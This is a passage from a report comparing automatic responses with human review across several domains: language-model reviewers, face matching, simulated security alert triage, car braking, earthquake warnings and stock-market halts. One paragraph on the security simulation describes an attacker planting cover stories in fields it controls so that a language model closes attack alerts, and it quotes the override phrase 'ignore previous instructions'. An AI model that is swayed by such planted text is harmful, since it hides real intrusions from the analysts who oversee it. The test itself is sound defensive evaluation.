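| Bad recommendations accepted (of 500) | 7 | 0 |
| Good recommendations rejected (of 500) | 195 | 300 |
| Total cost if both errors cost 1 | 202 | 300 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 15 | 300 | 300 |

The detailed account prevents seven misses but causes 105 extra false alarms, so it is worth using only if a miss is more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm (105 / 7 = 15).

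That ratio depends on half the recommendations being bad. If b is the share that are bad, the break-even ratio is

15 × (1 − b) / b

With one bad recommendation in 100, a miss would have to be nearly 1,500 times as bad as a false alarm. The figure of 15 is also uncertain, because it depends on only about four misses. Five models judged 19 bad recommendations three times each under these conditions, which makes 285 judgements, and they missed 1.4 percent. With two misses instead of four, the ratio would have been about 30.

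As in Howard's experiment, the text shown to the reviewers, in this case models, shifted their threshold but left their ability to tell good from bad about the same. Howard's volunteers moved towards the verdict they saw, whereas the models became more suspicious of a recommendation the more its author claimed to have checked it. Chen and colleagues did not test human reviewers on these tasks, so the difference may come from the task rather than the kind of reviewer.

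Without restaurant names, the stated reason for about 60 percent of false alarms was that the model couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Adding the names eliminated this reason and cut Qwen's false alarm rate with the most elaborate account from 96 to 65 percent. In the three models not made by Anthropic, false alarms still rose as the accounts became more detailed. Qwen was about as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94.4 out of 100) as when it rightly accepted one (94.9), so a supervisor couldn't use its confidence to find the false alarms.

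The Claude models' false alarm rates varied much less. Without restaurant names, they rose only from 22 to 30 percent and from 26 to 37 percent between no account and the most elaborate one. An owner who wants fewer false alarms might therefore gain more by changing the reviewer than by rewriting the accounts. There were almost no misses, but the evidence against every bad recommendation was in plain view, so this result is weak evidence about harder cases. A polished account might still hide an error that takes some effort to find.

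### Rare threats and low stakes

In most of the face experiments, half the pairs or lists contain what reviewers are looking for. By contrast, White and colleagues cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. An officer who reviews 60 lists a day would see a fraudulent application only about once every seven working days, even if the software always found the earlier photograph.

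People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. In an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger, cited in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024), people missed about 25 percent of mismatched faces when half the pairs were mismatches, and nearly 50 percent when a tenth were. Real impostors are much rarer than that. On a watchlist the rare event is a true match, so the same effect would presumably lead guards to dismiss more of the true alerts. The experiments with equal numbers of matches and mismatches may therefore underestimate how often human reviewers miss their targets.

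Mueller and colleagues tested how a face recognition system affected people's judgments of 160 pairs of faces, only 16 of which were mismatches. Londoners judged each pair first on their own and then with the system's help. One group of 54 saw a similarity score between 0 and 1, and another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". The system was right about every pair, and participants were told that it had been more than 99.9 percent accurate in earlier tests. Both groups improved by about the same amount with its help, but nobody reached 100 percent accuracy. How much people said they trusted AI was unrelated to how well they used the advice.

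The group that saw only the verdict became more willing to answer "match", and a wrong "match" is the dangerous error at a border. This shift appeared within the first 40 pairs. People who saw the scores were more cautious about pairs near the system's threshold, whereas those who saw only the verdict changed their confidence by the same amount for clear and doubtful pairs. Showing the score is an easy way to limit the bias, although this result rests on only 16 mismatched pairs, all of men.

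Little was at stake in these experiments. Mueller's participants received £4.50 whether or not they let an impostor through, and their answers didn't affect any real travellers. Mueller and colleagues think that officials who know the consequences of missing an impostor might be less inclined to answer "match". Higher stakes could also make reviewers reluctant to dismiss any alert, which would increase false alarms. White and colleagues suggest inserting known matches into the lists that officers check in their daily work. This would measure how often officers miss matches under real conditions, if they couldn't tell which lists were tests.

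## Automatic action compared with human response

Automatic action can be compared with human response on real roads, because manufacturers have sold some cars that only warn of a collision and others that also brake. In computer security, there is a direct comparison, but it is a simulation. For earthquakes, most of the answer follows from the speed of the waves, without any experiment.

### Isolating an intruder

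*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulates the network of a 200-employee company, modelled on published descriptions of Google's infrastructure. The simulated systems log more than 400,000 events a day. The simulation includes attacks, such as a stolen login or an insider abusing emergency access, and harmless activity that resembles them, such as an engineer using that access to repair a fault.

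Detection software combines weak signals about the same person or device and raises an alert when the total is high enough. A language model then reads the alert and up to 25 of the events behind it. It labels the alert "malicious", "benign" or "needs review" and gives a confidence score from 0 to 1.

Canale tested two response policies on 73 attacks over a day and a half of simulated time. Under one, an analyst checks every alert. Under the other, the system immediately isolates the suspect account or machine if the verdict is "malicious" with a confidence of at least 0.8, closes the alert if the verdict is "benign", and leaves the rest to an analyst.

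| | Analyst checks every alert | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained, of 73 | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Reviews per day | 76 | 6 |
| Automatic actions per day | none | 16 |
| Automatic actions per day against harmless targets | none | 2 |

The automatic policy was three times as fast but contained about half as many attacks. The detection software had raised alerts for only 39 of the 73 attacks, so both policies missed the other 34. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from alerts that the model closed. If each action and each review covers one alert, the model closed about 54 of the 76 alerts a day. Only about 33 alerts a day were false, so at least 21 of the alerts it closed each day were for real attacks.

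A related test on the same alerts supports this explanation. When Canale let a model close alerts by itself, Google's cheaper flash-lite left 17 of the 39 detected attacks with no open alert, and the stronger Gemini 4 left 12. The automatic policy contained 15 fewer attacks than the analyst.

The automatic policy was therefore faster because it acted on "malicious" verdicts, but it lost attacks because it also discarded "benign" ones. A system could isolate suspects immediately and still send every other alert to an analyst, but Canale didn't test this. Based on his figures, such a system would need about 60 reviews a day instead of 76 and should contain roughly as many attacks as the analyst did.

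The two medians also make the automatic policy look better than it was, because each leaves out the attacks that were not contained. The analyst contained more than half of the 39 detected attacks, while the automatic policy contained fewer than half.

The automatic policy's speed could still make up for containing fewer attacks. Leaving aside analysts' time and wrongful isolations, the automatic policy is better if the analyst's extra delay of about 20 minutes reduces the value of containing an attack by more than 47 percent (1 − 17/32). Even without that delay, containment wouldn't be instant. In a comparable set-up with flash-lite, the median time to detect an attack was about six minutes, although the model needed only about a second per alert. Most of the six minutes was presumably spent waiting for enough evidence to raise an alert.

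### A stricter setting

Canale also tried requiring a confidence of 0.95 before the system isolated anyone. Automatic actions fell from 16 to 14 a day, and wrongful ones from 2 to 1.3. Over the day and a half, that means 21 actions instead of 24, and two wrongful ones instead of three. A difference of one wrongful action can't show whether the stricter setting is worthwhile, and Canale doesn't report how many attacks that setting contained.

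Judging by their Brier scores, Flash-lite and Gemini 4 state probabilities too inaccurate for a threshold to separate certain from doubtful cases well. The Brier score measures how far stated probabilities are from what happened, and lower is better. Flash-lite scored 0.25, the same as if it had claimed 50 percent every time. Gemini 4 did somewhat better, at 0.18.

Canale had more success when he limited which alerts the model could close. In the complete system he recommends, a fixed rule sends the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and the model can close other alerts only if its confidence is at least 0.9. In three simulated periods, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's answer, and Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25. In three new periods, it lost four.

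Attackers can also target a model that closes alerts automatically. Canale let a simulated attacker write text into fields it controlled, such as the name of its own program, and try again after seeing the verdict. Within eight attempts, the attacker got flash-lite to close 56 percent of the attack alerts that the model had at first kept open. In a separate test, plausible cover stories worked, such as a program name claiming that the engineering team had authorised an urgent repair, while commands like "ignore previous instructions" rarely did.

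### What the simulation leaves out

The simulated company suffers about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real company of 200 people would. If attacks were 100 times rarer and harmless activity stayed the same, the 14 correct isolations a day would fall to one a week, while the two wrongful ones a day would continue. Only about one isolation in 15 would then be right, instead of seven in eight.

The simulated analyst is also more accurate than a real one would be. Canale models the analyst as a delay drawn from a working-hours distribution and does not describe the analyst dismissing true alerts, even with 76 alerts to check each day. Real reviewers make such mistakes, as the face-matching experiments found. However, an analyst would have to dismiss nearly half of the attacks that the simulated one contained to do as badly as the automatic policy.

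The test measures when an attack was contained, but not what the attacker had taken by then or how much harm it did to cut off an engineer in the middle of a repair. The simulated company also logs everything the detection software needs. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's detection methods found the planted attackers only once within a limit of 100 false alarms a day. The simulation is good evidence that automatic closing misses attacks, but weak evidence of how many a particular company would miss.

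### How fast intruders move

Field data can supply the length of the decision window, which the simulation lacks. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, measures "breakout time", the time between an intruder's first access and the move to other parts of the network. Among criminal intrusions in 2025, the average was 29 minutes and the shortest was 27 seconds. The simulated analyst's median response time was 28.7 minutes. At that speed, an analyst would reach about half of the contained attacks after an average intruder had spread, though the simulated attackers don't follow these timings. Automatic containment in 8.9 minutes would come before the average intruder spread, but after the fastest had.

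Theft can also begin before an analyst has opened the alert. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a group that stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account. Palo Alto Networks' *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity* (2026) reports that the fastest attacks took 72 minutes from first access to data theft. The two companies evidently measure different things, and both sell automated defences.

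Some criminals break in and then pass the access to another group, which does the serious damage. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which draws on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher explains that the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. The 22-second figure therefore reflects how well criminals have organised the hand-off and does not mean that the damage is complete by then.

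In the same investigations, intruders had spent a median of 14 days in a network before anyone detected them. For espionage and for North Korean workers hired under false identities, the median was 122 days. The delay in such cases comes from the lack of an alert, so it hardly matters if an analyst takes half an hour to respond to one. A company may want to isolate a laptop at once when it shows signs of ransomware, but investigate a suspected spy with care.

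Machines that investigate carefully take time too. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, tested language models on records of investigations from real security teams. A group of models that divided the work and looked up evidence had a false positive rate of 14.2 percent, compared with 24.9 percent for a single model with the same tools. The group's median time per alert was 152 seconds, compared with 45 for the single model. The group's time is shorter than the average breakout time but more than five times the shortest. The researchers didn't compare either system with human analysts.

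### Braking a car

A forward collision warning alerts the driver that the car is approaching the vehicle ahead too fast. Automatic emergency braking usually gives the same warning, then brakes if the driver does too little. It works much like veto mode with a countdown of about a second, since the driver can make the automatic response unnecessary by braking or steering away in time.

The decision window is so short that half a second can change the outcome. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h is two seconds from a stationary car when the warning sounds, and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. A driver who brakes after one second stops with about two metres to spare. A driver who needs one and a half seconds hits the other car at more than 30 km/h. Software that starts to brake after one second stops the car every time, provided it has recognised the obstacle.

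Crash records show a similar advantage. In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, compared police-reported crashes of cars with a collision warning, cars with a warning and automatic braking, and cars with neither. Cars with only a warning ran into the vehicle in front 27 percent less often than cars with neither, and cars with both did so 50 percent less often. Adding automatic braking to a warning therefore prevents nearly a third of the crashes that remain with a warning alone, reducing them from 73 to 50 for every 100 that occur with neither system. For crashes with injuries, the reductions were 20 percent with a warning alone and 56 percent with both.

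Later work with much more data found a larger difference. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers and the US government pool their records, reported in 2022 that warnings alone reduced such crashes by 16 percent, and warnings combined with automatic braking reduced them by 49 percent. Its 2025 update found that the reduction for cars with automatic braking rose from 46 percent in model years 2015 to 2017 to 52 percent in model years 2021 to 2023. None of these studies assigned cars to drivers at random, and people who pay for safety equipment may drive differently. This is less likely to explain the gap between the two systems, because a careful driver could have bought either one.

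These percentages leave out part of the harm from false alarms because they count only crashes in which the equipped car hits the one in front. If a false alarm makes the equipped car brake and another car hits it from behind, the percentages don't include that crash.

In 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 owners complained that their cars had braked with nothing in the way. A few mentioned collisions. The complaints amount to roughly one per 6,000 cars, but many drivers never report false braking, so the true rate is surely higher, perhaps much higher.

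NHTSA's 2024 safety standard includes two tests for false braking. The car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate in the road in one test and between two parked cars in the other. It fails if it adds more than 0.25 g of braking, about a quarter of the braking in a hard stop on a dry road. The tests cover two known causes of false alarms, but a car that passes may still brake for a shadow or a bridge. To estimate how often that happens, a regulator would need records from many millions of kilometres of ordinary driving.

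### Warning of an earthquake

An earthquake sends out fast waves that do little damage and slower waves that do most of it. Early warning systems detect the fast waves near the source and send a message ahead of the slower ones. The slower waves travel at about 3.5 kilometres per second, so they take about 29 seconds to reach a town 100 kilometres away. If the system needs eight seconds to detect the earthquake and deliver the message, the town gets about 20 seconds of warning. A town 30 kilometres away gets less than one second.

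Human review would take up nearly all of this time. If an analyst needed the 45 seconds that Bandlow and colleagues assumed for assessing an alarm, the damaging waves would have travelled about 185 kilometres before anyone was warned, and the people still ahead of them would be those who needed the warning least. Even a rule that waited two more seconds for further readings would extend the area without a warning by seven kilometres in every direction.

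Trains benefit from automatic braking because they take a long time to stop. A train travelling at 270 km/h that slows by one metre per second every second will still be moving at nearly 200 km/h after 20 seconds, but will have lost almost half of its energy. If a controller spends ten of those seconds deciding whether to brake, the train will have lost only a quarter. On Japan's high-speed lines, seismometers on the coast and beside the track cut the power when shaking passes a set limit, and the trains then brake by themselves. No high-speed train carrying passengers derailed during the great earthquake of March 2011, though nobody knows how many would have derailed without the system.

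ShakeAlert, which the United States Geological Survey (USGS) operates on the West Coast, sends its warnings without human review. On 4 December 2025, it reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. The warning went to phones through the national emergency alert system, the MyShake app and the phones' operating systems. Five members of Congress wrote to USGS that the warning had reached people hundreds of miles away, including in the San Francisco Bay Area (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025).

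According to USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), the software had misread signals from five seismometers:

- Three gave false readings because of faulty communications between Reno and the processing centres.
- One instrument had malfunctioned.
- One, in a built-up area, had picked up local noise.

Five stations seemed to agree, but three had the same fault, so the five provided less independent evidence than their number suggested. The software's safeguards against false signals failed. Mullin and colleagues asked whether USGS was considering additional checks. USGS is changing how the software recognises false signals, but intends to keep requiring extremely rapid detection and delivery. It doesn't mention adding a human reviewer.

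One false warning has to be weighed against how the system performs in real earthquakes. In December 2022, about three million people in northern California received a warning of a magnitude 6.4 earthquake near Ferndale. In July 2019, two strong earthquakes struck near Ridgecrest, but the warning app then used in Los Angeles sent no alert because the predicted shaking in the city was below its threshold. The app had worked as designed, but many residents complained that they had felt the shaking without a warning, and the city lowered the threshold.

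These examples are too few to give an error rate, but outsiders can calculate one for earthquake warnings. Seismometers record every sizeable earthquake whether or not the system sent a warning, so anyone can count the misses, which isn't possible for a street camera.

### Time, harm and reversal

The case for automatic action is strongest when people have almost no time to respond, a false response does little harm, and someone can easily undo it. The examples differ on all three conditions.

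| Automatic response | Time before the harm | Harm if the alert is false | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car brakes | One or two seconds | A fright, sometimes a collision from behind | Within seconds, but a collision is permanent |
| Phones warn of an earthquake | Up to tens of seconds | Brief alarm for perhaps millions of people | By itself, since nobody can recall the message |
| Train brakes | Up to tens of seconds | Delay for everyone on board | Staff restart the train |
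| Software isolates a laptop | Under a minute to months | One employee can't work | An analyst reconnects it |
| Software isolates a main server | Under a minute to months | The whole company may stop | An analyst reconnects it, but the lost work remains |

As with the gate, having little time to decide doesn't justify automatic action if a false alarm would do too much harm, so a company might isolate a laptop automatically but not a main server. Canale recommends automatic action only where confidence is high and a mistake would have little effect. Automatic braking meets a similar condition in most traffic, though less clearly when a lorry is close behind.

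If an automatic response is easy to reverse, a person can review it afterwards. At Canale's rate of two wrongful isolations a day, harmless employees would lose at most an hour of work a day in total if an analyst checked each isolation within half an hour. A real intruder would stay locked out during the check. Later review doesn't work for a car's false stop, because the stop and its consequences are over before anyone could review them.

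An automatic decision to close an alert seems even easier to reverse once someone finds the mistake, since an analyst only has to reopen the alert. But nobody complains about a wrongly closed alert, just as nobody complains when a watchlist camera misses a face, so someone has to check a sample of closed alerts to find the mistakes.

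## Automatic halts in financial markets

A trading halt looks easy to reverse, since trading resumes when it ends. Halts are also unusually well documented, because a fixed rule stops the market at a known second and exchanges record the orders and prices before and after. Economists can therefore treat them as natural experiments, which are events that nobody staged but that still allow some comparison.

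A price alert is harder to judge than a face match, because the exchange knows how far a price has fallen but not whether the fall is justified. If a company loses its main customer, its shares are worth less and a 10 percent fall may be justified. If many people sell at once and there aren't enough buyers, the price may drop just as far for no good reason. Both falls produce the same alert. Halting trade can help with the rush of selling, but it can't bring back the lost customer.

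### Why exchanges halt trading

On 19 October 1987, US share prices fell by more than a fifth. Part of the selling came from "portfolio insurance", in which large investors followed computer models and sold more as prices fell. The presidential commission that investigated the crash recommended trading halts that would apply to shares, options and futures together. It argued that a pause would give firms time to settle debts and check that their trading partners were solvent, and buyers time to notice low prices.

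US exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advice from trading firms. The circuit breakers work alongside price bands for single shares and pauses on individual exchanges.

| Mechanism | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide circuit breaker, levels 1 and 2 | S&P 500 index falls 7 or 13 percent below the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m. | All US share trading stops for 15 minutes |
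| Market-wide circuit breaker, level 3 | S&P 500 falls 20 percent at any time of the trading day | All US share trading stops until the next day |
| Price band | Price is stuck for 15 seconds at the edge of a band, typically 5 or 10 percent either side of its average over the last five minutes | Trading in that share or fund stops for at least five minutes |
| Exchange pause | The exchange's software detects that a chain of automatic sell orders would move the price too far | Trading in one product stops, in some cases for only a few seconds |

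No person has to approve any of these.

Exchanges have both raised and lowered the thresholds for market-wide halts. The only such halt before 2020 came in October 1997, according to the Westlaw Journal's *2020 hindsight*. The market closed early after falling about 7 percent, which many thought too small a fall to justify a halt, and the exchanges raised the thresholds. The market-wide halt did not trigger during the flash crash of 2010. *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), by the American exchange IEX, describes a consensus that it should have, and the exchanges lowered the thresholds. They made one change after a single apparent false alarm and the other after a single apparent miss, which is very little evidence for either.

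### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

The main US share indices were already down more than 4 percent on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 when they fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes, according to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets.

The fall began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that lets investors bet on the S&P 500 without buying the shares. At 2:32 p.m., one investor started a program to sell 75,000 contracts. The program was set to sell a fixed share of recent trading volume, with no limit on price or time. As other traders resold the contracts to one another, volume rose, so the program sold faster.

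Buyers were disappearing at the same time. In *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, Berman (2010) reports that he and other SEC staff found in the records that buy orders waiting in the market fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to 15,000 by 2:40, and to about 1,000 a few minutes later. The price fell by more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes, according to the official report, as quoted by Mother Jones (2010).

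At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that when trading resumed, selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with the recovery.

The timing supports that claim. The large seller's program also kept running until 2:51, so the end of that order can't be the only reason the price recovered. But buyers may have been about to return anyway, and we can't know what would have happened without the pause. If the pause did help, it was mainly by giving other software time to cancel and replace orders, because five seconds is too short for a person to work out what has happened. An advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major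 news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

The pause covered only futures. While the E-Mini recovered, hundreds of individual shares and funds collapsed, some to a penny. Shares in Procter & Gamble, a maker of household goods, fell as much as 36 percent. Trading firms told Berman's team that they had stopped buying because prices had moved so fast that the firms hit their own risk limits or suspected faulty data. The team had expected them to blame technical problems between exchanges.

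Many firms had their own automatic pauses, which started at different times. Each pause protected the firm that used it but removed a buyer from the market, so prices fell further and triggered more pauses, in a cascade where every participant was responding cautiously. Berman compares this to a stadium where half the crowd stands and half sits, so many people can't see.

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had slowed trading in many shares when they reached its own price limits. Firms told the SEC that the slowdowns worried them as a sign of trouble but did not stop them from trading. The slowdowns therefore turned out to matter less than they would have if they had blocked orders, as some observers thought. A halt can still spread alarm when firms are able to trade.

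The SEC responded by approving a common rule that paused trading in any large company's shares if their price moved 10 percent within five minutes. Price bands began replacing it in 2013.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US shares, lost more than $460 million because nothing stopped its trading automatically. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent out Knight's orders. The eighth still held an old program that no longer kept count of how much it had bought or sold. When 212 customer orders reached that server, it sent out millions of orders to fill them.

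Senior staff saw large positions building up as the market opened but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. Their monitoring screen raised no alerts, didn't show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. They looked for the fault while the server kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers run the old program too.

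Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then it had made four million trades. It held about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. On average, it lost roughly $10 million for each minute of delay.

The account that held these positions had a limit of $2 million, but nobody had connected the limit to the software that sent the orders. If the positions grew steadily, they passed the limit in about one second. An automatic stop at $2 million might have caused false alarms on ordinary days, because the account also held positions from other sources. Even an automatic stop at $500 million would have ended the trading within four minutes, when the positions were less than a tenth of their final size.

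Staff could also have prevented the loss before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., Knight's systems sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the fault. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and the employees generally didn't read them.

The Knight case shows the danger of diagnosing a fault before stopping the system. The millions of orders were reason enough to switch the server off, and staff could have kept looking for the cause afterwards. The case is a poor test of how well people judge an alert, because Knight gave its staff neither a usable alert nor instructions about when to disconnect a faulty system.

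### More than a thousand halts on 24 August 2015

By 2015, price bands covered every ordinary US share, as well as exchange-traded funds. These funds hold a collection of shares, often those in an index, and their own shares trade on an exchange. Trading firms normally keep a fund's share price close to the value of its holdings. If a fund share backed by $71 of holdings trades at $70, a firm can buy it, sell the holdings and keep the difference, and its buying pushes the fund's price up. To do this safely, the firm has to know what the holdings are worth and be able to trade both them and the fund.

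On the morning of 24 August 2015, after steep falls in Asian markets, E-Mini S&P 500 futures reached their overnight limit of 5 percent below the previous close, so CME paused trading in them for the five minutes before shares opened at 9:30. The NYSE's opening process is partly manual, particularly on volatile days. According to the SEC staff's summary, reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the NYSE had opened only 38 percent of its S&P 500 companies by 9:35. Some of their shares were already trading elsewhere, but without the usual opening prices, traders had no reliable guide to the value of funds on other exchanges.

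The price bands halted trading 1,278 times during the Aug. 24 market slide. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016) gives the SEC staff's breakdown, with 1,058 halts in 327 exchange-traded products and 220 in other securities. The halted products stopped trading more than three times each on average, although 80 percent of exchange-traded products had no halts.

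One fund that holds equal amounts of each S&P 500 company traded below $50 a share, though according to the fund analyst Dave Nadig its holdings were never worth less than $71 a share. InvestmentNews' *Wild market volatility puts fresh focus on workings of ETFs* reports that trading in the fund stopped ten times. For nearly an hour, it traded only in bursts of 15 to 30 seconds.

The bands also slowed the recovery, because they apply to rises as well as falls. *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump* (Nadig, 2015) highlights the SEC staff's finding that 60 percent of the halts came as prices were rising from their lows. A fund trading at $50 that should trade at $71 has to rise by 42 percent. If each band allows a rise of 10 percent from the last reopening price, trading halts at $55, $60.50 and about $66.55 before the fund can reach $71. Those three halts take at least 15 minutes in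 total, and anyone who trades before the price recovers does so at the wrong price. The halts on rising prices were probably false alarms, because the rises were correcting a mistaken price and posed no threat.

A reopening auction could have shortened the process by finding the right price at once. But according to SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*, brokerage head Eric Noll told the committee that market makers, which normally stand ready to buy and sell, had often stayed out of these auctions. The halts gave them time, but they had little reason to use it without reliable prices for the holdings.

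#### Similar funds with and without halts

Three funds that track the same index provide the closest thing to a control group for that morning. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) compares the gap between each fund's best buying and selling prices, which measures how costly it is to trade. In two of the funds, the gap was about six times its usual size. The third, iShares' S&P 500 fund, was halted twice, and between the halts its gap was more than 250 times its usual size.

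The holdings were nearly the same, so bad news about companies can't explain the difference. The halts may have driven traders away, but the fund must already have been in trouble to trigger its first halt. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy trace the halts to a surge in trading and a withdrawal of the firms that usually supply prices. Both would have made trading costlier even without a halt.

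When trading in a fund stopped, so did trading in its options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell the fund at a set price. Options on the halted funds then went without firm prices for longer than options on other funds, even when the analysts excluded the halts. Of the 462 funds studied, 90 had at least one halt, and 50 of those had more than four.

#### The halt that didn't happen

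The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger because the official S&P 500 index fell only 5.2 percent, short of the 7 percent threshold. The index understated the decline because its publisher was still using Friday's closing prices for shares that hadn't opened on the NYSE. The largest S&P 500 fund fell 7.8 percent, and the SEC staff estimated that its holdings fell 8 percent.

A market-wide halt might have prevented the uneven halts in funds and their holdings. It might also have been unnecessary, since the largest fund was back above its opening price by 9:40.

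ICI, which represents US fund companies, blamed part of the trouble on exchanges that reopened the same security in different ways. From 2017, other exchanges had to wait until a security's main exchange had reopened it before they could resume trading it. The exchanges also changed how they set the first price band of the day and removed the extra-wide opening bands for some securities.

### China's rule lasts four days

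On 4 January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker with two levels. A move of 5 percent in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7 percent ended it for the day. Individual shares could already rise or fall by no more than 10 percent a day.

The index reached both levels on the first day. Astro Awani's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* reports that the first halt began at 1:13 p.m. When trading resumed, turnover surged, peaking in the last minute before the market closed.

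It happened faster on 7 January. Quartz's *It took only 14 trading minutes to break China’s stock market today* reports that the whole day's trading lasted 14 minutes. According to DW, the fall from 5 to 7 percent took one minute. Regulators suspended the rule that evening. BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, put the week's loss by then at 12 percent in Shanghai and 15 percent in Shenzhen.

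The design gave traders a strong reason to sell quickly, because after the 15-minute halt, another fall of about two percentage points would end trading until the next day. The US rule leaves six percentage points between its first two levels and closes the market for the day only after a 20 percent fall.

The decline continued after the rule was abolished. The main Shanghai index fell by more than 5 percent on 11 January and by more than 6 percent on 26 January. It did not lose 7 percent on either day, so the rule may have turned moderate falls into larger ones. However, two days are weak evidence, and the news was different from when the rule was in force.

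### The magnet effect

The magnet effect is the tendency of a nearby halt to pull the price towards its own threshold. In a falling market it would work like this:

1. The price gets close to the threshold, and traders think a halt is likely.
2. Investors who may need cash, or who have borrowed to buy shares, worry that they won't be able to sell during the halt.
3. They sell immediately, although they would otherwise have waited.
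4. Some potential buyers hold back, because a halt would trap them too.
5. The price drops further and triggers the halt that everyone expected.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, models this reasoning mathematically. It compares how the same imaginary market would behave with and without a circuit breaker, according to MIT Sloan, where Chen teaches. One group of investors is more optimistic about shares than the other and borrows money to buy them. If optimists can trade at any moment, they can cut their debt gradually as prices fall. They can't do this once the market closes, so they have to reduce their borrowing before the halt. They can sell only to the pessimists, who pay less.

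In the model, the circuit breaker lowers prices, makes them more volatile and makes them more likely to reach the threshold that triggers a halt. Volatility rises most when pessimists own a small share of the wealth. In an open market they barely affect the price, but just before a halt they have to buy the shares that optimists can no longer afford to hold. In the basic model, a halt lasts for the rest of the day, which is closer to China's second threshold than to a 15-minute US halt.

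Real data are harder to read, because a price near a threshold is likely to reach it anyway. Suppose that the index is equally likely to rise or fall and that its typical move over half an hour (the standard deviation) is one percentage point. The chance that it touches the threshold within that time is

2 × Φ(−distance to the threshold / typical move)

where Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given value. From two points away the chance is about 5 percent, and from one point away it is about 32 percent. A careless observer could take the increase for a magnet effect, though this market has none. If fear of a halt made the typical move half as large again, the chance from one point away would rise to about 50 percent. A researcher would need more than 50 such approaches to distinguish reliably between 32 and 50 percent, and the S&P 500 has come that close to its first threshold on only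 a handful of days.

Price limits on single shares provide many more cases. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) used records of individual trades in Taiwan, where a share's price could then move by at most 7 percent a day. Prices sped up as they approached the upper limit, but there was only weak evidence that they did so near the lower one. This supports a magnet effect but fits poorly with panic as the explanation, because panic should be stronger when prices fall. Traders in Taiwan also faced a different problem from traders facing a halt, because the limits blocked trades beyond a set price without stopping the market.

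In contrast, the World Federation of Exchanges found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the US halts of March 2020, when a magnet effect should have made them rush. It also found that selling pressure eased after the halts and that prices reflected information better. The federation is the exchanges' trade body and has an interest in defending halts, but it based its findings on detailed trading records. The study covers only four halts, and three began so soon after the opening that traders had little time to rush.

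These results can all be right. A trader has more reason to sell early if the halt will last all day than if it will last 15 minutes, and China's rule set the threshold for its long closure very close to the threshold for the first halt.

### Four halts in March 2020

As the coronavirus spread, the S&P 500 reached the 7 percent threshold four times in eight trading days, according to the MWCB Working Group.

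| Date in March 2020 | Halt began | S&P 500 at the close, compared with the previous close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | Down 7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | Down 9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | Down 12% |
| 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | Down 5.2% |

On three of the four days, the market closed below the level at which it had stopped. That doesn't make the halts a failure, since the pandemic really had reduced the value of many companies. The index came within about a percentage point of the second threshold, 13 percent, on 16 March but never reached it, so none of these days repeated the pattern in China.

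The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm, and recommended keeping the thresholds. Its members ran the exchanges that had written the rule, and its advisers came from large trading and investment firms. They had the best data but also some reason to judge the rule favorably. Chen has asked whether the market needed to pause so often during a major fundamental shock.

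The halt on 16 March is the hardest to justify. It began one second after the market opened and interrupted the auctions that set opening prices, which most S&P 500 shares had not yet completed. The group still rejected a delay between the market's opening and the rule taking effect, because it had found no malfunction in the auctions that followed the halt.

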